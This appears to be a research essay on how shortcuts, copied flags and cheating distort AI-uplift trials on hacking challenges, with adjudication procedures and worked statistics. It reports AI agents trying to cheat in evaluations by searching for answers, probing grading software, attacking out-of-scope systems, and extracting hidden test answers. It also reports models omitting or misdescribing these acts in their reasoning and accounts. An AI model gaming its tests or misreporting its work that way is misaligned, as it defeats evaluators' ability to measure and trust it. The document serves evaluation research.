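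UK AISI did little that could have exposed a shortcut. Its staff read a sample of transcripts by hand, but only failed ones, from ten challenges. They also checked the length of every transcript, because a run with only one message from the model would have suggested a lucky guess or a broken grader. They found none that short, but an agent that searched for a while and then came across a leaked answer would have passed this test. A short transcript is also not suspicious in itself, since runs of fewer than 100 messages tended to succeed.

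The institute also had a language model scan some of the transcripts for refusals, resignation and odd language. The scanner, which the institute describes as rudimentary, read one message of commentary at a time and did not see the commands the agent ran, where evidence of a shortcut would usually be. The aims of the analysis explain much of this. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* gives four reasons to look beyond pass rates, and the three about measuring ability all concern models that can do more than their scores suggest.

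CTFJudge, a system for grading agents' work, comes closer to checking the path. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave a language model one expert write-up for each of 50 challenges and had it compare the agent's steps with the expert's. The model scores the agent's understanding of the weakness, thoroughness in the initial search, method of attack, technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability. The average of these six scores is the "competency index".

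The index and the flag count can rank models differently. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 of the 50 challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24, but Pro had the higher average index. Shao and colleagues take this to mean that Pro reasoned in a more structured and human-like way, while Flash was less systematic. They may be right, but the index measures how closely an agent's work resembles one expert's solution. An agent that captures a flag with a low index could have used a shortcut, a valid route that the expert didn't describe, or a clumsy version of the intended attack. Experimenters could use a low index to decide which solves to read first, but it isn't enough to disqualify a solve.

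### Adjudicating solves in a human trial

Adjudication is the step at which the evidence becomes a decision about each solve. The checks above supply the material for a procedure that a human trial could follow:

1. **Fix the classes before the first session.** For each challenge, the experimenters write down the intended solution, the other routes they would accept, and the evidence that would put a solve in each of the five classes, from intended to copied or looked up. They add a sixth, undetermined, for solves that the evidence can't settle. They try the rules on pilot sessions and, as CAISI did, reword any rule on which reviewers disagree.
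2. **Collect the same evidence in both arms.** If only the AI arm's computers keep a full record, shortcuts in that arm will be easier to find.
3. **Have two experts classify every solve separately, without knowing the arm.** They should see the unremarkable solves too. If someone first picks out the suspicious ones, that person's expectations decide who gets a closer look.
4. **Bring in a third expert where the two disagree.** New routes that nobody foresaw also go to this person, who decides without knowing which arm they came from and adds the decision to the rules for everyone.
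5. **Report how it went.** Readers need the number of solves in each class and each arm, including the undetermined ones, and how often the raters agreed before the third expert stepped in.

As an example of the agreement figure, suppose two raters sort 35 solves into shortcuts and valid solves. They agree on nine shortcuts and 21 valid solves, or 86 per cent of the total. One rater called 12 solves shortcuts and the other 11. Raters who assigned the same numbers of labels at random would agree about 56 per cent of the time. Kappa is (0.857 − 0.558) ÷ (1 − 0.558), or 0.68.

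Kappa can mislead when shortcuts are rare. If two raters each find one shortcut among 20 solves, but not the same one, they agree on 90 per cent of the solves and kappa is slightly below zero. That value fairly describes how well they recognise shortcuts, but it rests on two solves, so experimenters should report the raw counts beside kappa.

### Why chat logs make blinding hard

A rater who knows which arm a participant was in may judge the same conduct differently in each arm. For example, a rater who expects AI to encourage shortcuts could read an ambiguous solve as a shortcut in the AI arm and as resourcefulness in the control arm. Raters don't need to know the arm, although participants inevitably know whether they have a chatbot.

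It is difficult to hide from raters which participants used a chatbot. The chatbot fills part of the recorded screen, and its replies pass through the clipboard. Even if experimenters delete the chat window, a long script pasted all at once, with a neat comment on every line, is a strong hint. It is also difficult to hide which agent produced a record. Al-Kaswan and colleagues removed the agents' names from their records, but UK AISI found that one model used idiomatic or emotional language in about 30 per cent of its messages, which hardly any of the other models did. A rater who had read a few of its transcripts would soon recognise it.

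Deleting the chat also removes evidence of how the AI got the flag. If a chatbot with internet access found a published solution and passed on the flag, there might be no trace of this in the terminal, only in the chat. The chat log is also the best way to tell whether the AI worked out the attack or guessed the flag.

Experimenters can avoid some of this by having raters classify each solve in two stages. First, raters see only the commands, web requests and server logs that show what reached the target, and assign a provisional class. Then they see the chat logs and may change the class, but must record why. They also need to review the control arm's web searches and notes at the second stage, or only the AI arm's solves will get a second look. The experimenters then publish both sets of results, so readers can see how much of the difference between the arms depends on what raters learned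 once they were no longer blind to the arm.

They can also test the blinding by asking raters to guess the arm after the first stage, then comparing their accuracy with that of always guessing the larger arm. With 35 solves in one arm and 20 in the other, that baseline is 64 per cent. If raters are right 95 per cent of the time, the blinding has failed and they should report that.

### What practitioners say and what trials disclose

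For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (May 2026 version), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed researchers who run uplift trials. They report that experts favoured measuring sub-tasks, because a single result at the end of a long task loses most of the information. One expert proposed using several measures of performance at once. Another suggested asking specialists and decision-makers, before the trial starts, how well the chosen measure represents the real-world ability.

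One expert pointed out that studies of misuse have to restrict participants to a few pathways, and that finding no uplift on one doesn't rule out uplift on the others. A trial that accepts only the intended solution is easier to score, while looser rules give raters more work. But the stricter trial may reject the routes by which AI would help a real attacker.

The experts worried more about the control arm getting hold of AI than about flaws in the tasks. One expected this kind of cheating to be far more common than in a drug trial, where patients who don't receive the drug usually can't obtain it. Suggested remedies include monitoring the control arm's use of AI, blocking websites, and an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. An amnesty would work just as well for copied flags and leaked methods, and it might reveal sharing that happened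 away from the computer. Some experts would remove the data of people who broke the rules, but the people who remain in the two arms may then no longer be comparable.

One expert also suggested piloting the tasks with AI agents, and Paskov and colleagues note that this could expose brittle tasks and unintended ways to score before any human takes part. They also mention blinding the people who score the results as a partial remedy for the effect of expectations.

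Published trials include little detail on how researchers checked the solution path. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, nine had been published, four were under review, and three were unlikely ever to be published because of security or commercial concerns. Published results often omit important details of the method. One expert said the documents AI companies publish with their models make it "very difficult to know what was actually done", including whether participants had a day or a week.

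RAND's summary of its trial covers the number of participants, the models, the completion rates, the speed of those who finished and the refusals. It doesn't mention how the researchers verified solves, whether they recorded sessions, or whether they found any shortcuts. A summary of that length would probably omit these details even if the researchers had checked every solve, so the omission doesn't show whether Aguirre and colleagues checked, or whether the flags behind the 18-point difference among novices all came from valid solves. RAND's later re-test with agents does disclose one irregular path, the model that used another's progress, so somebody there noticed how at least one solve came about.

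Releasing transcripts would let outsiders check how agents reached their solutions. When people discovered that agents on SWE-bench could read a project's later history, they could use the published logs to assess how much this had affected the leaderboard. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had run it with access. When secrecy prevents full release, CAISI suggests sharing a representative subset, or at least the test settings and review method.

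Recordings of people raise privacy concerns that agents' transcripts don't, but some experimenters have found a way to share them. SRI's dataset replaces participants' names with codes and includes the raw recordings, the cleaned logs, and tables that show, for each challenge, how many people took the path the bias predicted.

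## Whether people with AI help take shortcuts more often

A trial could test whether the share of solves that are shortcuts differs between people with and without AI. It would assign people to the two groups at random and have experts classify every solve without knowing who had AI. No published trial appears to report that comparison. RAND's trial is the obvious place to look for it, but the summary by Aguirre and colleagues doesn't mention shortcuts.

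The remaining evidence is indirect because none of it compares people randomly assigned to work with or without AI. It comes from tests of AI agents working alone, contests in which people used AI, and a year-long study of one student.

### Two ways to count shortcuts

Two measures can give opposite answers about whether people with AI help take shortcuts more often. The shortcut share is the number of shortcuts in an arm divided by the number of solves, and it shows how far to trust a flag from that arm. The shortcut rate is the number of shortcuts divided by the number of people in the arm, and it shows how many percentage points shortcuts contribute to the completion rate.

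Suppose an experiment has 40 people with AI and 40 without. Without AI, 10 people capture the flag, three of them through a shortcut. With AI, 20 capture it, four of them through a shortcut. Shortcuts account for 30 per cent of the flags captured without AI and 20 per cent of those captured with it, so a flag from the AI arm is better evidence of skill. But people with AI took shortcuts more often, since 10 per cent of everyone in that arm took one, compared with 7.5 per cent in the arm without AI.

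### Agents working alone

In a July 2026 study, UK AISI counted attempted shortcuts in its own hacking tests. In each task, a model has to find a flag in a simulated environment while staying in scope and following rules. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A second language model, the monitor, read the full record of each run and marked any run where the first model went out of scope or broke a rule. UK AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating that staff had found by hand.

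The Decoder gives the rates for all five models but the number of runs only for GPT-5.4, which had 475. The other four percentages each match a whole number of runs out of 475, so those models probably had 475 runs too. The confidence intervals below assume this.

| Model | Runs in which the model tried to cheat | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11–17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 10–16% |
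| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9–14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6–12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5–10% |

Runs on the same challenge tend to turn out alike, so the true intervals are wider. The data are probably enough to distinguish the first row from the last, but not adjacent rows. UK AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts, but any false alarms left after the revisions would make the figures too high.

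These rates count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded, so The Decoder is imprecise when it writes that GPT-5.4 "cheated" in 14.1 per cent of runs. The institute reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in the results it reports. It calls a cheat successful only if nobody caught it, so its statement doesn't show how many attempts produced a flag that a reviewer then rejected. Guessing the flag seems to work very rarely, since none of the guesses that CAISI found was right.

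An attempt to cheat also isn't always an attempt at a shortcut. UK AISI lists three common kinds of behaviour:

- **Searching the internet for solutions.** If this works, the flag is a looked-up one.
- **Probing the evaluation software for the answer.** If this works, the agent has used an exercise flaw.
- **Attacking systems other than the target,** including the one the model runs on. This breaks the rules whether or not it leads to a flag.

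According to The Decoder, OpenAI's models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Anthropic's mostly bypassed the restrictions on their own working environment. In the test that had accidentally been made impossible to solve, one model targeted the institute's evaluation infrastructure so persistently that it set off a security alert.

UK AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that the way a company trains its models matters a good deal. It tested five models from two companies, so it could have detected only a strong link. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat nearly twice as often as Mythos Preview, so what a human trial finds about shortcuts with one company's model may not hold for another's.

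When asked what they had done, the models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts, and they described the conduct as wrong less than half the time. Often a model mentioned the action but called it allowed, perhaps because it had misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning was also an incomplete record. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, had written nothing down in 87 per cent of cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent of its cases. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

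Experimenters may also get a false account of how a flag was found in trials with people. A participant may ask an agent how it found the flag and, in good faith, repeat a false answer in a write-up.

### People working with AI

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) recorded how people used AI during a 24-hour contest on a university campus. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study and used an AI assistant that ran on Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers saved 2,299 messages from 38 of them.

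Before the contest, 80 per cent of the group expected to work with the AI by trial and error, and most said they preferred to understand code before running it. During the contest, they mostly handed the AI the whole problem, most commonly by pasting in the challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". They rejected fewer than 1 per cent of the commands the AI suggested, and took a median of 23 seconds to reply with a command's output. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed six of the chat logs and concluded that users were acting as an interface between the AI and the computer, apparently without judging the steps themselves.

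Some of the weakest teams gave the AI the same challenge again and again, which Tang and colleagues call "answer shopping". Others asked it for the flag. Answer shopping worked 13 per cent of the time, compared with a 27 per cent success rate for novices in general.

The logs contain conversations, not the commands that reached the target or the data that came back. Tang and colleagues didn't sort the solves into intended ones and shortcuts, and they acknowledge that teams may have captured some of the flags credited to individuals. The challenges were new, which made published solutions unlikely. The study had no randomly assigned group without AI. It therefore suggests that people would rarely notice if an AI proposed a shortcut, but doesn't show how often an AI proposes one.

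The competitions in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* come closer, because the organisers checked whether the submitted records led up to the flag. Teams got no credit for a challenge if they submitted a correct flag without the steps that would produce it. The organisers found eight invalid submissions, two in 2024 and six in 2025. In 2025, 42 teams had valid submissions, so if the organisers counted both valid and invalid submissions by team, about one in eight was invalid.

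In the typical case, a script did the right mathematics to break a pair of encryption keys, but its last line printed a flag already written into the script. The judges couldn't tell whether the team had solved the challenge and tidied up the script afterwards, or had taken the flag from somewhere else, such as a published solution. Copying was easy in the competition's standard track because the organisers distributed the correct flags with the challenges so that solutions could be checked.

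Other submissions were invalid because people had told an agent how to solve the challenge when it was supposed to work alone. An uplift trial would accept such a solve, so the eight cases include different kinds of violation. Every team also used AI, so the cases don't show how often teams without it would have submitted a flag they couldn't account for.

The same organisers found the drift towards delegation that Tang and colleagues saw. They had a language model label 48 conversations between people and AI, and it labelled 29 as led by the AI. Those conversations averaged fewer than two rounds. People checked the AI's output in only 19 of the 48. The labels are rough, since human reviewers agreed with only 12 of the 15 they checked.

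Whether an AI takes a shortcut depends partly on the person in charge of it, and some contestants did restrain theirs. One team told its chatbot not to suggest editing the challenge's files or adding new ones. In the beginners' class, 14 of 18 teams built safeguards into their agents, including ones that stopped the agents from reading the flag directly.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) follows one novice for almost a year. The novice, who was also one of the two researchers, was a computer science student with about six years' experience running computer systems but none in hacking contests. She attempted five challenges from an Austrian competition, using a framework that lets language models operate hacking tools. The researchers logged her strategies and report that she tried many and spent little time on each.

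The study's definition of a failed attempt covers running an exploit that doesn't work, testing an idea and submitting a possible flag, so the number of attempts can't separate guessing from attacking. The study compared the student with 29 people who had tried the same challenges the year before, but those people reported their own solution times, and only 31 per cent of them said they had no experience of using AI in their work. Even with better records, one student's results couldn't show how often people with AI help take shortcuts.

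Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) at the University of Warwick observed live contests and interviewed two experienced players and an organiser for *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*. They describe the interviews as illustrative, and one interviewee had seen an outline of the study beforehand. They didn't check individual solves, but they report a head-to-head match in which an agent solved the challenge and submitted the flag before its own player realised he had won. If experimenters had asked that player for his solution path when the match ended, he couldn't have given it.

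### Why a bigger contest doesn't help

NeuroGrid, the Hack The Box event, had far more teams than any of these studies, but its solve counts don't distinguish AI teams that used the intended solutions from any that read a flag out of a forgotten setup file.

Solve times don't show who took shortcuts either, because a very fast solve can be a competent attack or a shortcut. According to Help Net Security, the best AI teams were several times faster than the best human-only teams, although AI teams were marginally slower overall. Even a complete record of every team's solution path wouldn't isolate the effect of AI, because teams chose whether to use it, and people who enjoy automating things may look for loopholes more than others do.

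### More attempts

AI makes each attempt faster, so people can try more things in the same time. They would then stumble on more shortcuts, but they would also find the intended solution more often. Since most people stop at the first flag, they may not end up taking shortcuts more often.

Suppose each thing a participant tries has a 2 per cent chance of being the intended solution and a 0.5 per cent chance of being a shortcut. The share of solves that are shortcuts is then

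shortcut share = 0.5 ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 20 per cent

and it doesn't depend on the number of tries. Someone who tries ten things captures the flag 22 per cent of the time, and someone who tries 100 captures it 92 per cent of the time. The shortcut rate rises from 4.5 to 18 per cent, but one solve in five is a shortcut in both cases.

If AI only lets people make more attempts, they therefore find shortcuts at a higher rate, but the share of solutions that are shortcuts stays the same. The share changes only if AI makes shortcuts easier to find by a different factor from the intended solution. If AI quadruples the chance that a try is the intended solution and doubles the chance that it is a shortcut, the share falls to 11 per cent. If AI doubles the chance of a shortcut but doesn't help with the intended solution, the share rises to 33 per cent. The arithmetic is crude, because people try promising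 things first, but it shows that the disagreement is about how much AI helps with each kind of solution.

### What the AI knows

A chatbot can list the usual names of forgotten files, the default passwords of common programs and the places where challenge authors tend to put flags. A novice without AI might think of few of these. If a challenge comes from an old contest, the model's training data may also include a published solution, so the model could supply the answer without internet access.

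But models know the textbook attacks at least as well. Given the bakery site's error message, a chatbot will almost certainly suggest SQL injection, which is the intended solution. Macaulay and colleagues say that the best agents now solve easy and medium cryptography challenges from start to finish, because these use well-known attacks that a model can recognise and adapt. A person who gets a working attack from a chatbot in a minute has little reason to look for a shortcut such as a forgotten file.

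Whether AI help makes shortcuts more common probably depends on the challenge. On a standard challenge, AI helps most with the intended solution, so the share of flags captured by shortcuts should fall. On a challenge that requires an unfamiliar idea, AI may not help with the intended solution, while a leaked file is as easy to find as ever, so the share should rise. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction. If it is right, an average over all the challenges in a trial could show no difference between the groups with and without AI, because the fall on some challenges would cancel out the rise on others.

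### What people do when they are stuck

People without AI take shortcuts too. Control participants can usually search the web, where a published solution is as useful to them as to an agent. Some picoCTF teams submitted each other's flags in 2014, before they had chatbots to help them. People without AI also get stuck more often, and someone who has spent two hours on one login form has a stronger motive to ask a friend than someone who got through in ten minutes.

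This is a reason to expect a higher share of shortcuts in the control arm, though a weaker one in a supervised room than at home over several weeks. People in the AI arm can take shortcuts too. In RAND's trial, half the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and some of them may have turned to other sources of help.

A person who takes a shortcut usually knows it, and may hold back if the rules forbid it. When participants run whatever the AI suggests within half a minute, that restraint depends on the AI. An AI with the rules in its instructions may follow them more strictly than a tired student would, but the models in UK AISI's tests were also given rules and tried to break them in roughly one run in ten.

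### Chatbots and agents

These arguments apply differently to chatbots and agents. A chatbot that just exchanges messages receives only what the participant pastes in. It can suggest looking for `backup.zip`, but it can't find the file itself, so the participant has to type the address. The participant therefore carries out every step and could, in principle, describe each one afterwards. RAND tested chatbots of this kind.

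An agent explores the target itself by listing files, trying addresses and reading configuration, so it will find a leftover answer if there is one, and it may use it without telling anybody. The agents in UK AISI's tests and CAISI's searches worked this way. Their cheating rates are weak evidence about participants with chatbots, and the same is true of RAND's uplift figures for participants with agents.

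The rate of attempted cheating could also be higher per participant than per run. If an agent tries to cheat in 10 per cent of runs and a participant starts it five times on the same challenge, the chance that it tries at least once is 41 per cent, assuming the runs are independent. In its 2026 contest, CyLab Academy logged automated scanning and bursts of wrong flags submitted too fast for a person, which is what unsupervised agents would produce.

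On the other hand, agents may need shortcuts less. Claude Code solved all of RAND's challenges in tests by Sperisen and colleagues, and an agent that can quickly carry out the intended attack will often finish before it finds a flaw that would allow a shortcut.

Chatbots probably change how often people take shortcuts only slightly, and reduce it on textbook challenges, while agents probably make shortcuts more common wherever an exercise has leftover answers or an open internet connection. This is a guess based on how the tools work and on tests without human participants.

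### An experiment that would settle it

A trial could test this directly by planting shortcuts. Unintended shortcuts are too rare and varied to count reliably in a group of ordinary size, and experimenters who find one in time will usually fix it.

The trial would randomly assign participants to one of three arms: web search without AI, web search with a chatbot, or web search with an agent. Everyone would get fresh machines, unique flags and the same written rules, which would also go into the instructions for the chatbot and the agent. The challenges would be new. Half would be textbook problems and half would require an unfamiliar idea, to test whether the effect of AI reverses as the intended solution gets harder.

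Each participant attempts six challenges. In three of them, chosen at random for each person, the experimenters leave a second flag where a careless author might, such as in a setup file on the bakery site. The scoring server accepts both flags with the same message but records which one the participant submitted. The server can therefore detect use of the planted shortcut without human judgement or information about which arm the participant is in. Experts still need to review the remaining solves for guesses, borrowed methods and flaws that nobody planted.

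The other three challenges have no planted flag, so the experimenters can use them to estimate how many people who took the shortcut would have solved the challenge without it. If the planted flag raises completion by 12 points in the control arm and by 2 in the agent arm, most people with agents who took the shortcut would have solved the challenge anyway. The experimenters can measure this separately from how many people took the shortcut.

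The shortcut rate should be the main result because it counts everyone assigned to the arm. The shortcut share is still worth reporting, but it covers only people who captured a flag, so it has the same weakness as RAND's comparison of finishing times.

Suppose 10 per cent of people without AI take a planted shortcut and 20 per cent of people with it do. With one planted challenge per person, a trial needs about 200 people in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A trial of RAND's size would have only about a 42 per cent chance. With three planted challenges per person, the trial would need about 93 people in each arm, or roughly 280 in total, if one person's results on different challenges correlate at 0.2. Allowing for more than one comparison between arms would increase the number needed somewhat.

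Planting flags makes the challenges less realistic. The experiment measures how often people take a shortcut that is there, not how often ordinary challenges contain one. A participant who reads a setup file because real attackers do so has done nothing wrong, so prizes should count both flags equally. The experimenters should explain the planted flags afterwards, which an ethics board would probably require anyway.

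Starting with finished trials would take less work. Any research team that recorded its sessions could have two experts classify the captured flags by the rules described earlier and publish the counts for each arm. They would be small and would cover only the shortcuts that existed in that trial's challenges, but they would be the first such counts from people randomly assigned to work with or without AI.

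## How unequal shortcuts distort the measured effect of AI

No published trial seems to count shortcuts separately for each group, so this hypothetical example shows how much they could matter. Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 people to work with AI and 100 to work without it, give everyone the same challenge, and have experts classify every solve without error. Real reviewers make mistakes, which would add to the uncertainty.

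| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 100 | 100 |
| Flags captured | 20 | 35 |
| Shortcuts | 2 | 12 |
| Valid solves | 18 | 23 |

A researcher who only counts flags will report an uplift of 15 percentage points. That gap has two parts:

gap in flags (15) = gap in valid solves (5) + gap in shortcuts (10)

Chance aside, AI access did cause all 15 extra flags, but ten of them are extra shortcuts.

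### When shortcuts cancel out

If two people in each arm had taken a shortcut, the AI arm would have captured 25 flags and the control arm 20. The gap would be 5 points, the same as the gap in valid solves, so the researchers could have measured the effect of AI correctly without classifying the solves.

Even when a shortcut is equally easy to find in both arms, it doesn't cancel out exactly. It adds a flag only if the person who finds it would otherwise have failed, and the AI arm has fewer such people. Write p for the share of an arm that can solve the challenge properly, and s for the chance that anyone else finds a shortcut. The share that captures a flag is then p + (1 − p)s, and subtracting one arm from the other gives

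measured uplift = (1 − s) × (p with AI − p without AI)

If s is 10 per cent and the two values of p are 23 and 18 per cent, the arms capture 30.7 and 26.2 flags on average, and the measured uplift is 4.5 points instead of 5. If half of the unsuccessful participants found the flaw, the measured uplift would be 2.5 points, but experimenters would probably notice a flaw that common.

Shortcuts distort ratios more than differences. In the same example, people with AI are 28 per cent more likely to solve the challenge properly but only 17 per cent more likely to capture a flag.

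Shortcuts distort the measured gap even when they make up the same share of flags in both arms. If one flag in five is a shortcut, the 20 flags in one arm and the 35 in the other include 16 and 28 valid solves, so the gap in valid solves is 12 points rather than 15.

Flag counts can also understate the effect of AI. Suppose eight of the control arm's 20 flags came from shortcuts, because people who got stuck asked their friends, but only four of the AI arm's 35 did. The control arm then has 12 valid solves and the AI arm has 31, a gap of 19, while the gap in flags is 15.

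In a trial with 40 novices per arm, four extra shortcuts in the AI arm would add 10 percentage points to the measured effect of AI. That error is large compared with the effects that real trials report, such as the 18 points that Aguirre and colleagues measured for novices.

### Three ways to score the same trial

The researchers in the invented trial know which 14 solves were shortcuts, but they still have to decide whether to count those solves as successes, count them as failures, or drop the 14 people from the analysis.

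To compare the results, they can compute z, which is the gap between the arms divided by its standard error, a measure of how large a gap chance typically produces. If p is now the completion rate of both arms together,

z = gap ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/people in AI arm + 1/people in control arm))

When every flag counts, p is 55 out of 200, or 27.5 per cent. The standard error is 6.3 points, so z is 15 ÷ 6.3, or about 2.4, which exceeds the two-sided threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

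| Scoring rule | Control arm | AI arm | Uplift | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag counts | 20 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 15 points | 2.4 |
| Shortcuts count as failures | 18 of 100 | 23 of 100 | 5 points | 0.9 |
| Researchers drop shortcut takers | 18 of 98 | 23 of 88 | 8 points | 1.3 |

Only the first result is statistically significant. Researchers who choose a rule after seeing the data could therefore report either that AI clearly helps or that the trial found no clear effect, and both reports would be based on accurate counts.

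The 95 per cent confidence interval for the second result runs from about −6 to +16 points. Even an uplift of 15 points is compatible with that, so the result doesn't show that AI is useless. The interval for the first result runs from about 3 to 27 points.

### Why dropping people breaks the randomisation

Random assignment makes the arms comparable only if they are kept as assigned. Dropping the people who took shortcuts neither rewards nor punishes them, but it removes people based on what they did after assignment. Having AI affected whether people took shortcuts, so the remaining 88 and 98 people are no longer two random samples from the same population.

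Dropping them can make AI appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose AI doesn't improve anyone's hacking, and exactly 20 people in each arm can solve the challenge. As before, 12 people with AI and two without it take a shortcut.

- **If all the shortcut takers would otherwise have failed**, the researchers drop only failures. The completion rates are 20 of 88 and 20 of 98, and AI seems to add 2 points.
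- **If all the shortcut takers could have solved the challenge**, the researchers drop only capable people. The rates are 8 of 88 and 18 of 98, and AI seems to reduce completion by 9 points.

Drug trial researchers have long dealt with similar problems. They usually analyse patients by the treatment they were randomly assigned, whatever happened later, which *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* calls "intention to treat". A newer guideline, ICH E9(R1), uses the term "intercurrent events" for events after the start of treatment that change what a measurement means or prevent researchers from taking it. Taking a shortcut in a hacking experiment is one, because it changes what a captured flag means.

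*A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* describes a pain treatment trial in which some patients break the rules by taking extra painkillers. Researchers can use those patients' pain scores as they are, which is like counting every flag. They can give those patients the worst possible score, which is like counting shortcuts as failures. Or they can treat the later scores as missing and estimate what they would have been without the extra painkillers.

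*From Concept to Claim* summarises the guideline's two other strategies. One uses only measurements from before the event. In a hacking trial, researchers could apply it by scoring the steps a participant completed before finding the shortcut.

The other approach, principal stratification, studies only people who would not take a shortcut in either arm. Dropping those who took shortcuts does not isolate this group. Roughly ten more people took shortcuts with AI than without it, so the control arm probably contains about ten people who would have taken one with AI. Nobody can identify them, so they stay in the control arm while their counterparts are dropped from the AI arm.

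Statistical corrections can help a little. Some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested adjusting for such problems when analysing the data, for instance by giving some participants more weight. If novices take most of the shortcuts, researchers can give extra weight to the novices who didn't, which restores the original mix. They can't do this for traits they didn't measure, such as patience.

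### What the shortcut takers would have done

Ideally, the researchers would know how many people would have solved the challenge if it had contained no shortcut. They can't observe this, because most people who capture a flag stop working. Let a be the share of the 12 shortcut takers with AI who would have solved the challenge properly, and c the share of the two without it. Then

uplift = (23 + 12a) − (18 + 2c) = 5 + 12a − 2c

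Counting every flag amounts to setting both shares to 1, which gives 15 points. Counting shortcuts as failures sets both to 0, which gives 5. Neither figure is an extreme, because the two shares can differ:

- **Lowest possible uplift.** None of the 12 would have solved the challenge and both people in the control arm would have. The completion rates are 23 and 20 per cent, so the uplift is 3 points.
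- **Highest possible uplift.** All of the 12 would have solved it and neither of the two would have. The rates are 35 and 18 per cent, so the uplift is 17 points.

The bounds of 3 and 17 points require no guesses about anyone's ability, but they don't account for chance. Taking the lower end of the confidence interval around 3 and the upper end of the one around 17 gives a range from about −8 to +29 points.

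A single estimate of the uplift requires values for a and c. Burket and colleagues found that teams in picoCTF 2014 later solved the challenge themselves in 68 per cent of copying cases, and that figure is one candidate for both values. The uplift is then 5 + 8.2 − 1.4, or about 12 points, with a z of about 1.9, just short of significance.

The 12-point uplift is only an illustration, because those teams were school students without AI, and the server had rejected their copied flags, which gave them a reason to keep working. The figure also doesn't cover other kinds of shortcut. The share varied from 25 to 100 per cent between challenges, which would put the uplift between 7.5 and 15 points.

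Experimenters who detect a shortcut during the session can narrow the bounds by giving the participant a repaired copy of the challenge and offering the same prize for solving it. Suppose five of the 12 people with AI succeed, and one of the two without it. The completion rate is then between 28 and 35 per cent in the AI arm and between 19 and 20 per cent in the control arm, so the difference is between 8 and 16 points. Some uncertainty remains because people who failed the repaired version might have solved it with more time. The method also assumes that finding the shortcut didn't teach anyone the intended solution.

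### METR's three figures for one model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, had to make the same choice when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scoring rule determined the result. The model worked alone on software tasks, so the test isn't evidence about people working with AI.

METR was trying to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon, using the method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, which the agent usually finishes much faster than a person would.

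In its 26 June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within its constraints. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used for grading. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

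| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

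METR looks for suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review them before anyone changes a score. Even a perfect list of cheating runs would have left METR with the same choice between rules.

The figures are much further apart than in the invented trial because a time horizon has no upper limit. In the trial, 14 shortcuts among 200 people can move the result by only 14 points. METR's result depends on where a curve crosses 50 per cent. If the cheating runs on the longest tasks count as successes, the curve may hardly have begun to fall by the end of the test, which would put the crossing point far beyond any task METR has tried. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the two higher figures are both above that limit.

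Discarding the cheating runs also changed the test METR had designed, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR doesn't have to worry that it removed an unusual kind of participant, since one run of an agent can replace another.

METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol from other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This fallback is reasonable for a developer's model, which people test in many ways. A trial with human participants usually has no second source of evidence, because few people run such trials and fewer could repeat one.

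### Should a shortcut count?

Researchers who study misuse have a good reason to count every flag. Real attackers don't care whether a system's owner foresaw the weakness they use, and AI may help them largely by suggesting many things to try. If researchers exclude every solve that the challenge author didn't plan, they may miss that benefit. Counting every flag also spares them from judging individual solves, where their own expectations could influence the result.

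If only the attacker's result matters, solves that used a forgotten setup file or a neighbour's flag shouldn't count, because neither would get an attacker anything from a real target.

The opposite position is to count no shortcuts, on the grounds that they provide no evidence about real targets. METR's standard rule works this way, and it suits cases where an agent broke its instructions. It also guards against the worst error in the invented trial, reporting a 15-point gap when the gap in valid solves is 5 points.

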